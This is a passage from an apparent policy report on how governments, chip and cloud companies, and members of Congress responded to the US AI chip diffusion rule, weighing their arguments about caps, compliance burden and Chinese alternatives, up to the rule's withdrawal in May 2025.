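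Virkkunen also telephoned Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, according to a written answer to the Polish parliament by Standerski (2025), a deputy minister for digital affairs. Virkkunen told Standerski on 16 January that discrimination between member states was incompatible with single market rules, and that the Commission expected the United States to exempt them all.

The single market lets goods and services move between EU countries as they would within one country. The diffusion rule would have divided that market into countries exempt from US chip caps and countries subject to them. A French company could have installed any number of H100s in Paris, but would have needed a licence or an authorisation to send more than a small order to Warsaw. A company headquartered in Poland would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Berlin. Investors would therefore have had a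 reason to choose a site in an exempt country over one in a capped country, no matter how much of its allowance the capped country had left.

Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February, lists 17 capped member states. It also summarises a question to the Commission about the division of the market and of the EU's common approach to AI. The Parliament planned no resolution, so the debate would not produce a formal position. Its trade committee discussed the restrictions separately, according to Agence Europe.

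The EU also had supercomputers in the capped countries. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that five of the nine machines the EU had commissioned were in Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal, and that the EU planned three more in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Chips already installed would not have counted towards a cap, but Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, pointed out that a new AI centre would need upgrades within three years. He said he could not imagine why BIS had exempted Germany but not Luxembourg.

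Hoos also mentioned restricting the supply of chipmaking machines as a possible means of retaliation. American chip designers depend on these machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands can supply, but he thought restrictions might badly damage ASML itself. The Commission instead asked member states for their positions, which several had sent by 6 February, and promised to raise the matter with the Trump administration.

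The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, objects to the exclusion of several countries from the exempt list. The ministers warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market and harm to their national AI industries, and offered to work with the European Commission and Washington on a solution.

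The countries' rank under the rule mattered more in this protest than the size of the cap, which can hardly explain it. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so its allowance would have come to one H100 for every 28 people, compared with one for every 29,000 in India. Fortune (2025) described Poland and the Baltic states as key American allies, and Harithas expected them to feel slighted, "bitterly so", after their strong support for American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

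### Poland's campaign for exempt status

Poland's government left a detailed record of its lobbying because members of parliament asked what it was doing. It first complained that it had received no warning. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said on 15 January that the United States had not told Poland about the decision and did not understand that it had "a loyal ally". His ministry told the Polish Press Agency that nobody had ever consulted it, according to the agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). President Andrzej Duda said, in remarks that Small Wars Journal translated, that Poland had ended up in "the second basket" and that this would harm the country.

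Polish ministers acknowledged that the cap would matter little in the short term. Standerski said on Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its limit, or fewer than 5,000 H100s. He said the cap would not stop AI development in Poland that year or the next, but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland, 2025). In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) also expected little immediate effect.

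After the dispute was over, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called it "a storm in a teacup". He said the quota had been five times what Poland needed, but that "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups". By then he had a reason to play the matter down, but his estimate fits what Standerski had said in January.

Polish diplomats told the US embassy on 14 January that being placed in the lower group could make Poland less attractive to investors. The government had just declared that it wanted the country to lead Europe in building AI data centres. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had run a state AI research centre, took the rule to mean that capped countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence, a concern that did not depend on how many chips Poland was using in 2025.

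The Americans whom Polish officials met in the first week could not explain why Poland had been left out of the exempt group. Embassy staff did not know, and the next day the ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, promised further consultations. On 16 January Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, suggested that the US might review Poland's status, but gave no details.

After Trump's inauguration, Polish officials raised the restrictions again with the new administration. A deputy minister met a Commerce Department official on 22 January, and Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice-President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February. Sikorski discussed it with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Poland also used its rotating presidency of the EU's Council, where member governments meet, to urge the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to seek an end to the restrictions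 on behalf of the whole union.

Standerski told a parliamentary committee in February that the new US administration would review comments from governments and companies until 15 May, according to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). In March he told Reuters that Poland had "a big chance" of exempt status, according to a copy of the report on Froggyweb.

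Under the rule, Poland could double its cap through government assurances. One member of parliament asked what the ministry had done to obtain the higher limit, and whether it had prepared any controls to offer Washington as a guarantee. Standerski listed meetings in reply but described no such controls. Another member asked whether Poland had been given its rank because it had no law excluding high-risk suppliers of network equipment, a category that in European debates usually means Huawei and ZTE. In a separate answer, Standerski listed Poland's cybersecurity agencies and spending but did not say whether the lack of such a law had affected the country's rank.

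Poland had little reason to pursue assurances, which would have doubled a chip allowance it was barely using but kept it among the capped countries. Its officials wanted an exemption from the cap, but BIS had published no procedure for earning one.

When the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal in May, it argued, much as Poland had, that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (PAP, *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*). The Associated Press described the decision as a response to complaints from both the technology industry and other countries (PBS, *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Because companies were asking for the same thing, it is unclear how much the foreign complaints mattered.

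Polish politicians nevertheless competed for the credit. Some attributed the decision to a recent meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate, while Gawkowski pointed to the government's months of lobbying. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent dismissed the claim about Nawrocki, noting that Reuters had reported in April that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

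### India and the size of the cap

Unnamed Indian officials told the news agency PTI on 16 January that they were "evaluating the impact" (The Week, *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export*, 2025). Ashok Chandak, president of an Indian electronics and semiconductor association, expected little effect in the short term but was more worried that companies planning large data centres could not be sure of getting licences. *Modi Government Will Discuss AI Chip Export Curbs with Trump Soon* (Agarwal, 2025) reported that officials thought the limits manageable for a year or two and intended to raise them with the new administration.

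On 13 February, Trump and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, launched a technology partnership called TRUST at the White House. They promised a joint plan to build AI infrastructure in India faster, much of it with American technology. The diffusion rule was still in the regulations, so the US government was promising to help India build data centres while limiting the chips it could put in them.

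Officials from both countries discussed this conflict on 10 April at a meeting in India with company representatives, lawyers and researchers. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that an executive of an American semiconductor company predicted that India would soon pass its cap, which about 17,000 of the newest chips would fill. (That number implies an average of about 46,000 TPP per chip, which is between the ratings of a B200 and a GB300.) The executive also warned that the 7 percent limit could restrict American cloud companies that were already large in India.

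The participants generally agreed that Washington should revise the rule, but they did not ask it to abandon limits altogether, and Chaudhuri and Mohanty still called the rule's rationale sound. The recommendations were to simplify the security requirements and to base each country's cap on its population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. Population alone would have raised India's cap more than 40-fold. These recommendations are weaker evidence of the Indian government's view than a ministerial statement would be, because many people at the meeting did not speak for the government.

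Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, told an interviewer that India was in talks with the United States to ease the restrictions (Grover, *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*). Vance's visit to India in April may have opened another round. The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* cites unnamed insiders who said the government was considering new negotiations after the visit, though the article mistakes the three-year cap for a yearly one.

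In July 2025, the opposition member Asaduddin Owaisi asked in the lower house of parliament whether the government had sought a higher rank or an exemption for India. Jitin Prasada, the junior technology minister, replied in writing that the United States had issued the rule in January and rescinded it on 13 May. He then described India's own AI programmes, without confirming or denying that India had made either request. With the rule gone, he had little to gain from discussing a dispute with Washington.

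### Separate deals in the Gulf and Asia

A government could also bargain without protesting, so public silence would not mean that it accepted the cap. The United Arab Emirates already had a memorandum of understanding with Washington. Harithas expected the Emirati government to welcome the clearer procedures and thought its companies were well placed to obtain national authorisations.

The United Arab Emirates soon sought more than the rule allowed. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, visited Trump in March 2025. The White House then announced that the Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia had promised $600 billion of investment and trade in January. Offers this large let both governments negotiate directly with the president, and both later obtained more chips than the country cap would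 have permitted.

Malaysia and Washington discussed the diversion of chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times in March that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that his government would tighten its oversight of data centres. These measures resemble what BIS had hoped to obtain through government assurances, although Malaysia was negotiating with an administration that was about to drop the cap. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said in May that his country's trade talks with the United States had covered its access to advanced AI chips.

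Israel and Switzerland might have had to change their foreign policy to join the exempt group. The Diplomat suggested that Israel and Singapore could join if they firmly adopted Washington's position on China. Harithas linked Switzerland's exclusion to its neutrality. If he was right, better security and audits at Swiss data centres would not have been enough. But BIS had said that it chose the exempt countries for their measures against chip diversion, which a neutral country can also adopt.

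### China's protest and its rival offer

China already faced a near-ban on AI chips, but the rule also threatened its companies' purchases through other countries. China Daily's *EU officials express concern over US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry firmly opposed the rule. The ministry called it an abuse of export controls and promised to protect Chinese interests.

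Capped countries could also turn to China, whose foreign ministry had offered developing countries help with AI infrastructure, models and training in an action plan published before the rule. The Diplomat saw this as the opposite of the American approach. But it said governments would hesitate to accept, because Washington was unlikely to raise the cap of a country that cooperated visibly with China, and because Chinese chips were slower and in short supply.

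A capped government could threaten to buy chips from Huawei, but in early 2025 it would have had trouble buying them on a large scale. Harithas reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B could perform 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip at the time. He also reports that analysts expected China to make about 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million faster ones in the United States alone. He thought China would supply its own companies first.

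### The predicted "Third Way"

Harithas expected the capped countries to seek exempt status first. Many commentators assumed that those that failed to get it would move closer to China, but Harithas thought a group of them could instead build their own "mid-tier AI stack", with chips, software and models good enough for ordinary use but not the best in the world. He called this a "Third Way" and compared it to China's drive for self-sufficiency after the US sanctioned Huawei in 2019.

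In his account, governments would first claim as much of their allowances as they could and give national projects priority over private buyers. Neighbouring countries might then pool their computing power. In the longer run, governments could design chips for particular industrial and commercial tasks, perhaps using RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without a licence fee. Open models would reduce their dependence on American developers. He acknowledged that most RISC-V projects for AI were at an early stage and that switching away from Nvidia's software would be expensive.

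Harithas's prediction assumed that the pressure would last. He thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep the rule and expand it, but Trump's administration withdrew it after four months, so the absence of a bloc is only weak evidence against him. Governments' actions in those months fit his expectation that they would first try to join the exempt group. The one organised group of protesters, in Europe, was asking to be let in. Capped countries also had little reason to act together under the rule, since each could negotiate for itself and members of a bloc that annoyed the US government might have lost their chance of a better rank.

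India came closest to building the kind of industry he described, but its government had launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, ten months before the rule. One of the mission's aims is a sovereign ability to develop generative AI. Startups and universities can rent its chips for about 65 rupees an hour, according to IANS (2026). India is using the chips to train its own models, which reduces its dependence on American developers but not on American hardware, since most of the chips are American designs.

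Indian chips would be better evidence for a Third Way. In January 2025 Agarwal reported that the government was discussing an Indian GPU with industry and a state computing centre, and presented the plan as a response to the restrictions. This report is the most direct link between the rule and such a project, although it names no official who made the connection. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the technology ministry, later called Indian AI chips a key priority, but as part of a broader policy on innovation, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. Even after the withdrawal, industry leaders still called for self-reliance because of growing demand and concern about control over data, according to India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*.

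Some Europeans also hoped the rule would help local suppliers. Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, told Science|Business that the controls were "very good news" and a possible wake-up call. He recommended investment that he stood to gain from. In February 2025, Poland's digital ministry announced a semiconductor project the day after Standerski's parliamentary briefing on the cap. The ministry spoke of technological sovereignty, but the project's purpose was to attract foreign investors.

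The EU made its largest commitment in a trade agreement with the United States in the summer of 2025. It pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to stop them from leaking to "destinations of concern", according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would buy 1.3 to 1.6 million H100s. The joint statement did not name China, but Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* reports that analysts saw several indirect references to it. The EU thus offered the kind of help against diversion that BIS had wanted from capped governments, but through a trade deal that covered all its members.

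India likewise sought a more dependable American supply. In February, Business Today (2026) described an interim trade deal with the United States as protection for India's AI plans and said the diffusion rule had "rattled" the country's technology companies. In June, Indian officials attended a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. They told the US government that sudden export restrictions could cut off systems India had come to rely on, according to Anand Patel's *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reported that Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had promised not to withdraw access once granted.

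Europe had just seen an example of such a restriction that month, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Commerce Department, affecting users in Europe and elsewhere. Virkkunen responded by calling Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026), almost the same words that she and Šefčovič had used about chips in January 2025. Harithas was right that governments would worry about depending on Washington's goodwill, but up to mid-2026 India and the EU mostly responded by asking Washington for firmer promises. Their efforts to make their own AI chips remained small or at an early stage.

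| Government | Main complaint | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Division of the single market | Public statement, call to Raimondo, collection of members' positions | Withdrawal; pledge to buy $40 billion of US chips |
| Poland | Lower rank, no consultation | Lobbying for exempt status, directly and through the EU | Withdrawal before any change of rank |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Lower rank, division of the single market | Joint protest | Withdrawal before any change of rank |
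| India | Quantity, uncertain licences | Talks with Washington | Withdrawal; promise of continued access in 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Unclear; Harithas expected it to welcome clearer procedures | Separate negotiations | More chips than the cap allowed |
| Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Separate negotiations | More chips than the cap allowed |
| Malaysia | Unclear | Promise of closer oversight | Withdrawal |
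| Singapore | Access to advanced chips | Trade talks | Withdrawal |
| Israel and Switzerland | Unclear | Unclear | Withdrawal |
| China (embargoed) | Abuse of export controls | Formal protest | Earlier controls stayed in force |

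## Which companies opposed the rule, which supported it, and their arguments

American companies began objecting to the diffusion rule before BIS released it, because its contents had leaked. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, started a series of blog posts in December 2024. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), he called the draft a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip of the 1990s that would have let US investigators listen to private calls. Nvidia, Microsoft and several trade associations also opposed the rule. The AI developer Anthropic defended it, and members of Congress wrote letters on both sides.

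### Chip sellers

The caps would mainly have limited sales by Nvidia, which held more than 80 percent of the GPU market, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell on the day BIS released the rule. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, complained in a statement that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control hardware already common in gaming computers. His point about gaming was misleading, since the rule largely exempted gaming cards.

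The caps probably would not have reduced Nvidia's total sales by much. In August 2026, with no caps in force, the company said supply was limiting its growth. Chips it could not ship to Malaysia could have gone to Texas, if buyers there had the space and power for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, asked BIS in April for "a significant rethink". It wanted BIS to use the country groups already in the export regulations, and objected that more than 20 NATO allies were among the capped countries, though the actual number was 19. It also said, correctly, that anyone can rent computing power without owning a chip, and that chipmakers cannot control this. That argument would have shifted some of the regulators' attention from the association's members to the cloud companies that buy their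 chips.

Other associations made similar complaints. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, had joined four other groups in a December letter to the Biden administration, partly about the rush to finish the rule. TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, to review the rule.

### Oracle and Microsoft

Glueck agreed that the United States should keep China from buying large numbers of the latest chips, but he wanted to regulate only the very largest data centres, which he thought used too much power to hide. Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent. He did not show how he got this figure, and it cannot be right as a measure of sales, because the United States alone hosted about three-quarters of the computing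 power in large AI clusters. The figure is close to the share of UN members that the rule capped, which was 152 of 193, or 79 percent.

Oracle had a direct interest in the 7 percent limit on what an American cloud company could place in one capped country. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a capped country, though Glueck did not mention Malaysia in his two 2025 posts. If Oracle spent two-thirds of that on chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each, it could buy 144,000 to 173,000 H100s. To stay within the limit, it would have needed 2.1 to 2.5 million H100s worldwide. That is about a fifth or more of the roughly 10.7 million H100 equivalents that five of the largest American technology companies, including Oracle, together owned at the end of 2025.

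Oracle's foreign business became more valuable after the rule's withdrawal. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said Oracle was helping OpenAI expand outside the United States and deal with export controls, and called Oracle a "one-stop-shop for any country", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025).

Microsoft asked for a narrower change in a February 2025 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. It urged Trump to remove the numerical limits but keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers use AI. It said customers in capped countries were already worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in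 Poland.

This request suited Microsoft, which could afford the security standards more easily than a small competitor could. Without the limits, Microsoft also would not have had to hold back its plans in Malaysia, which came close to 7 percent of its computing power. The proposal had merit as policy too, because inspections and customer checks addressed diversion more directly than the caps did.

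### Anthropic's support

Anthropic buys computing power to train and run its Claude models and does not sell chips. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on 29 April, argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for a large expansion both at home and abroad. The company wanted the expansion to happen in the United States. A cap on foreign buyers would have left more chips for American developers, including Anthropic, and made it harder for Chinese competitors to obtain them.

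Commercial advantage may not fully explain Anthropic's position. In September 2025, it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee. It presumably lost some customers as a result.

Anthropic asked BIS to tighten the rule in several ways:

- Reduce the 1,700 H100s that a buyer in a capped country could import each year without a licence, an order worth about $40 million. It left the new number to the officials who review buyers.
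- Require governments of countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to adopt similar export controls, prevent smuggling and remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
- Give BIS more money and staff for enforcement.

It would also have loosened the caps for countries with strong data-centre security, letting their governments obtain more chips through such agreements. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, warned that smugglers could make several purchases just under the 1,700 limit. The rule already barred a single corporate group from doing this, but a smuggler could have set up several unrelated companies.

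Some of Anthropic's evidence of smuggling was weak. Anthropic described a woman who had hidden processors in a false pregnancy bump, but these were Intel processors for ordinary computers. It also cited 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, which is too low a price for leading AI chips. Nvidia's spokesperson told CNBC that such stories were "tall tales", but that reply did not address Anthropic's stronger example, a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged fraud over $390 million worth of servers.

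### Economists' objections and letters from Congress

Researchers outside the industry also criticised the rule. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* describes the limits on capped countries as "byzantine" and warns of a worldwide scarcity of computing power created by the US government. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a comment that American developers need customers worldwide because foreign users supply data for improving models and their payments help recover the roughly $1 trillion that investors had pledged to AI over four years.

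This is a better argument against restricting models than against restricting chips. Under the caps, customers in India could still have used an American model over the internet, and the developer would still have received their data and money. The caps would have hurt the developer only if customers needed the model to run nearby, for speed or because of local data laws, and the country had too few chips to run it.

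In Congress, members of both parties supported the rule, while Republicans wrote the letters asking for its withdrawal. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP supported it before its release and wanted BIS to refuse advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Express Support and Call For Redlines*, 2025). Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, asked Lutnick to strengthen the rule (Warren and Hawley, 2025). They blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for a delay in the earlier controls, during which Chinese companies had stockpiled chips. Warren repeated the request in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to lead BIS (Reuters, *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China*, 2025).

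Seven Republican senators asked Lutnick in April to withdraw the rule before 15 May and propose an alternative. They warned that companies in capped countries might develop technology outside American control (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Two House Republicans wrote a similar letter but would also have accepted fundamental changes to the rule (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025). They were most concerned that chipmakers would lose the revenue that pays for their next generation of chips. After the withdrawal, Alford (2025), another House Republican, praised Lutnick's decision and asked for a replacement soon.

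Some members of Congress wanted to save parts of the rule. In July 2025, Warren and Rounds (2025), again a senator from each party, asked for a replacement that would keep most training computers in the United States and require strong security abroad. They conceded that the diffusion rule was too complicated and burdensome, as critics had said. A year later, Warren was still pressing Kessler to confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

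Besides objecting to the rush and secrecy, opponents mainly argued that companies could not reasonably comply, that the rule favoured the largest American cloud companies, and that buyers facing caps would turn to Chinese chips.

### The burden of compliance

Opponents often cited the rule's length as evidence of its burden. Nvidia's Finkle put it at more than 200 pages, Oracle's Glueck at 168 and Microsoft at 41, probably because they were counting different versions (the leaked draft, the typescript and the Federal Register's small print). Neither the three companies nor the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the cost of compliance or the number of licences required.

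The rule's limits allow a rough estimate of the number of licences. Buyers in capped countries needed an ordinary licence mainly for purchases above 1,700 H100s a year. If each licence covered 1,700 chips, about 29 would have filled a country's cap. Filling all 152 caps would have taken about 4,500 licences over three years, or 1,500 a year, but most countries would have bought far fewer chips than their cap allowed.

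Smaller licences could have raised the total considerably. The exception for small orders did not cover sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew who the final customer was. Another exception covered making chips and servers but not repairing them. A company might therefore have needed a licence to sell a few servers through its usual distributor or to refurbish them. The association was right about these problems, but BIS could have fixed both without changing the caps.

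Its most technical complaint concerned the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS published a day after the diffusion rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the two rules together closed most of the loopholes through which Chinese buyers had obtained chips from manufacturers. Under the foundry rule, BIS presumed that many advanced chips still in production were controlled AI chips unless a trusted company could show otherwise. The association feared that BIS would count the same chip again in each country it passed through during production. In its example, chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million added 2.7 million to the countries' totals. But BIS counted only chips moved under a licence, and private manufacturers could have moved most chips in production without one, so the example probably exaggerates the problem.

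The security standards for authorised data centres would have been expensive to meet. Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, said that no foreign data centre met FedRAMP High, because it requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction. Read literally, this requirement would have disqualified every foreign site. BIS can't have intended that, but a company would have wanted written confirmation before spending money on a site.

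### Large and small cloud companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association accused BIS of creating a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American ones. The percentage limits for universal authorisations support the claim about smaller companies, because they allowed a small company few chips abroad. A large company could also have spread the cost of audits and guards over more chips.

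The association also expected companies to apply for licences early and for more chips than they needed, partly to use up a country's cap before competitors could. BIS required purchase orders, which would have made this expensive. Large companies with a universal authorisation would not have used the cap, which might have left more of it for smaller buyers.

Large American companies had a less clear advantage over local ones. The five large technology companies owned about 2.1 million H100 equivalents each on average at the end of 2025, so each could have put about 150,000 in one capped country. A local company with a national authorisation could have owned 100,000 by then and 320,000 in 2027. To put 320,000 there, an American company would have needed 4.6 million worldwide. But the local company had to win BIS's approval and probably needed an agreement between governments.

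Glueck denied that the rule helped companies like his, writing that "we don't need a ride". He calculated that a company could use its full 7 percent in only three and a half countries before reaching the 25 percent limit for all capped countries, and concluded that most countries would get no chips from authorised American companies. His arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because no company had to use its full 7 percent anywhere. Within the 25 percent limit, a company with a million H100s could have put about 1,750 in each of the 143 capped countries he counted.

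The rule favoured large cloud companies over small ones but still restricted the large ones, which explains why Oracle and Microsoft could oppose it.

### Whether buyers would have turned to Chinese chips

Nearly every opponent predicted that buyers subject to the caps would turn to China. Microsoft and the two House Republicans compared AI chips to 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei had become a leading supplier. But Huawei could make network equipment in large quantities and often sold it for less than its competitors. It could repeat that success with AI chips only if it had enough to export.

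Glueck argued that buyers could make up for slower Chinese chips by using more of them. He also thought foreign orders would give Chinese chipmakers money that their government would otherwise have to provide. The Semiconductor Industry Association said Chinese cloud companies were already expanding abroad, citing a Huawei data centre in Egypt and new foreign services from Alibaba. Huawei had announced the Egyptian site in May 2024, eight months before the rule, so the caps did not cause that expansion. The use of Chinese models also doesn't show that buyers want Chinese chips, because open models also run on Nvidia chips.

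The defenders replied that China had few chips to spare. In its comment to BIS, Anthropic said that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's newest AI chip in early 2025, performed about half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only about 20 percent of the chips manufactured for its predecessor, the 910B, worked. Software was also an obstacle because developers had written most of their tools for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek reportedly expected Chinese hardware and software to take years to become a real alternative.

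The 910C performed about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 12,480, or 79 percent of an H100's. A buyer with plenty of electricity could still have used it for many purposes, so Glueck was largely right about the chip's usefulness. The number of chips was a much bigger problem for his argument.

Kessler, by then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. These estimates are far below the 1.8 million that analysts had expected for 2025, according to Harithas. The estimates may cover different models, and some analysts may have counted dies, and each 910C contains two. The table assumes every chip performs like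 a 910C.

| Estimate | Chips | H100 equivalents | Country caps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, most Huawei could make in 2025 | 200,000 | 158,000 | 3 |
| Bloomberg, output in 2025 | about 300,000 | 240,000 | 5 |
| Bloomberg, planned output in 2026 | 600,000 | 470,000 | 9 |
| IAPS, chips Huawei could build from TSMC's dies | 1 million | 790,000 | 16 |

The last row overlaps with the others, because Huawei probably used many of TSMC's dies in its 2025 chips. Huawei's entire planned output for 2026 would have filled only about 40 percent of the AI data-centre space projected for Malaysia in 2027. Chinese developers, who could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, wanted that output too.

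Even so, China could have supplied a few countries for political reasons. A tenth of its planned output for 2026 would have been about 47,000 H100 equivalents, enough to nearly double the supply of a country that had used up its allowance under the rule. The supply figures are therefore strong evidence against a general move to Chinese chips, but not against a deal with one or two important governments.

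Malaysia briefly seemed to be making such a deal. On 19 May 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 and would be the first outside China to use them on a national scale. Her office retracted the remarks the next day without explanation. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the project was a private company's initiative that the government had not endorsed.

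The 3,000 chips would have equalled about 2,400 H100s, or 5 percent of Malaysia's cap. Teo also made her announcement a week after Washington had said it would not enforce the caps, so a shortage of American chips under the rule can't explain it. The retraction is also weak evidence that Malaysia preferred Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia was in trade talks with the United States, and BIS had warned when the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls.

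Huawei looked for other foreign customers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had offered small numbers of its older 910B chip, in the low thousands, to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any sales. In December, the head of its South Korean business said it would start selling AI chips there in 2026. The rule had exempted South Korea from its caps, so Huawei was also seeking buyers that the caps would not have limited.

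By the end of 2025, no foreign government or data centre had publicly bought Ascend chips in numbers close to a country cap. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia could have afforded them but had obtained licences for Nvidia's chips instead. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes or exports, so the 600,000 for 2026 is a planned figure rather than reported output.

These few Ascend purchases are weak evidence against the opponents' prediction that buyers would turn to Huawei if they could not get enough of Nvidia's chips. From May 2025, buyers in most capped countries could order American chips without any national limit, so both sides would have expected few Ascend sales. No country ever met the conditions for a fair test, which were that it had used up its cap, had been refused a national authorisation and still wanted more chips.

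The production figures are better evidence, since Huawei's factories had the same limits whether or not the caps applied. Foreign orders might have encouraged Huawei to expand, as Glueck predicted, but money was probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic cited a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in its chip industry in 2025 and 2026. A full cap of H100s would have cost a country about $1.25 billion. Spending that amount on Ascend chips instead would have added less than 2 percent to China's forecast investment. Huawei also had customers at home for the chips it could make. Export controls kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and extra orders would not have changed that.

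The rule's defenders were mostly right that China could not have replaced the American chips that the caps held back in 2025 and 2026. Their argument is less certain for 2027, the last year of the caps, when Huawei might have had more chips to export and the caps would have been furthest below what large buyers wanted.

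## The withdrawal of May 2025 and the repeal of November 2026

For months Trump's officials told reporters that they wanted to make the diffusion rule "stronger but simpler", a phrase that could please both the senators who wanted tighter controls and the chipmakers. They withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, and had not yet agreed on a replacement.

### The review in spring 2025

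In late April, officials were considering replacing the tiers with a licence requirement for every country, with terms set in agreements between governments, according to three people familiar with the talks (Reuters, in the Taipei Times, 2025). One of the three said the limit on small orders might fall from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, called the plan "a work in progress".

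Dropping the tiers in this way would have tightened controls on allies, because a German company that could buy freely under the diffusion rule would have needed a licence. It would also have left governments without published terms to plan around. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. He would have had more to offer if every country's chip supply depended on negotiation.

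Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 8 May, set out four options: revise the tiers, restrict exports to everyone including allies, repeal the rule without a replacement, or bargain country by country. It favoured revising the tiers. Under its proposal, the exempt group would grow to include Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union, India would get a higher cap, and cloud companies would no longer face the 7 percent limit. The small-order limit would drop to about 300 H100 equivalents, then double each year for three years, reaching 2,400, above the original 1,700. Carnegie warned that country-by-country bargaining would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the State and Commerce departments could handle.

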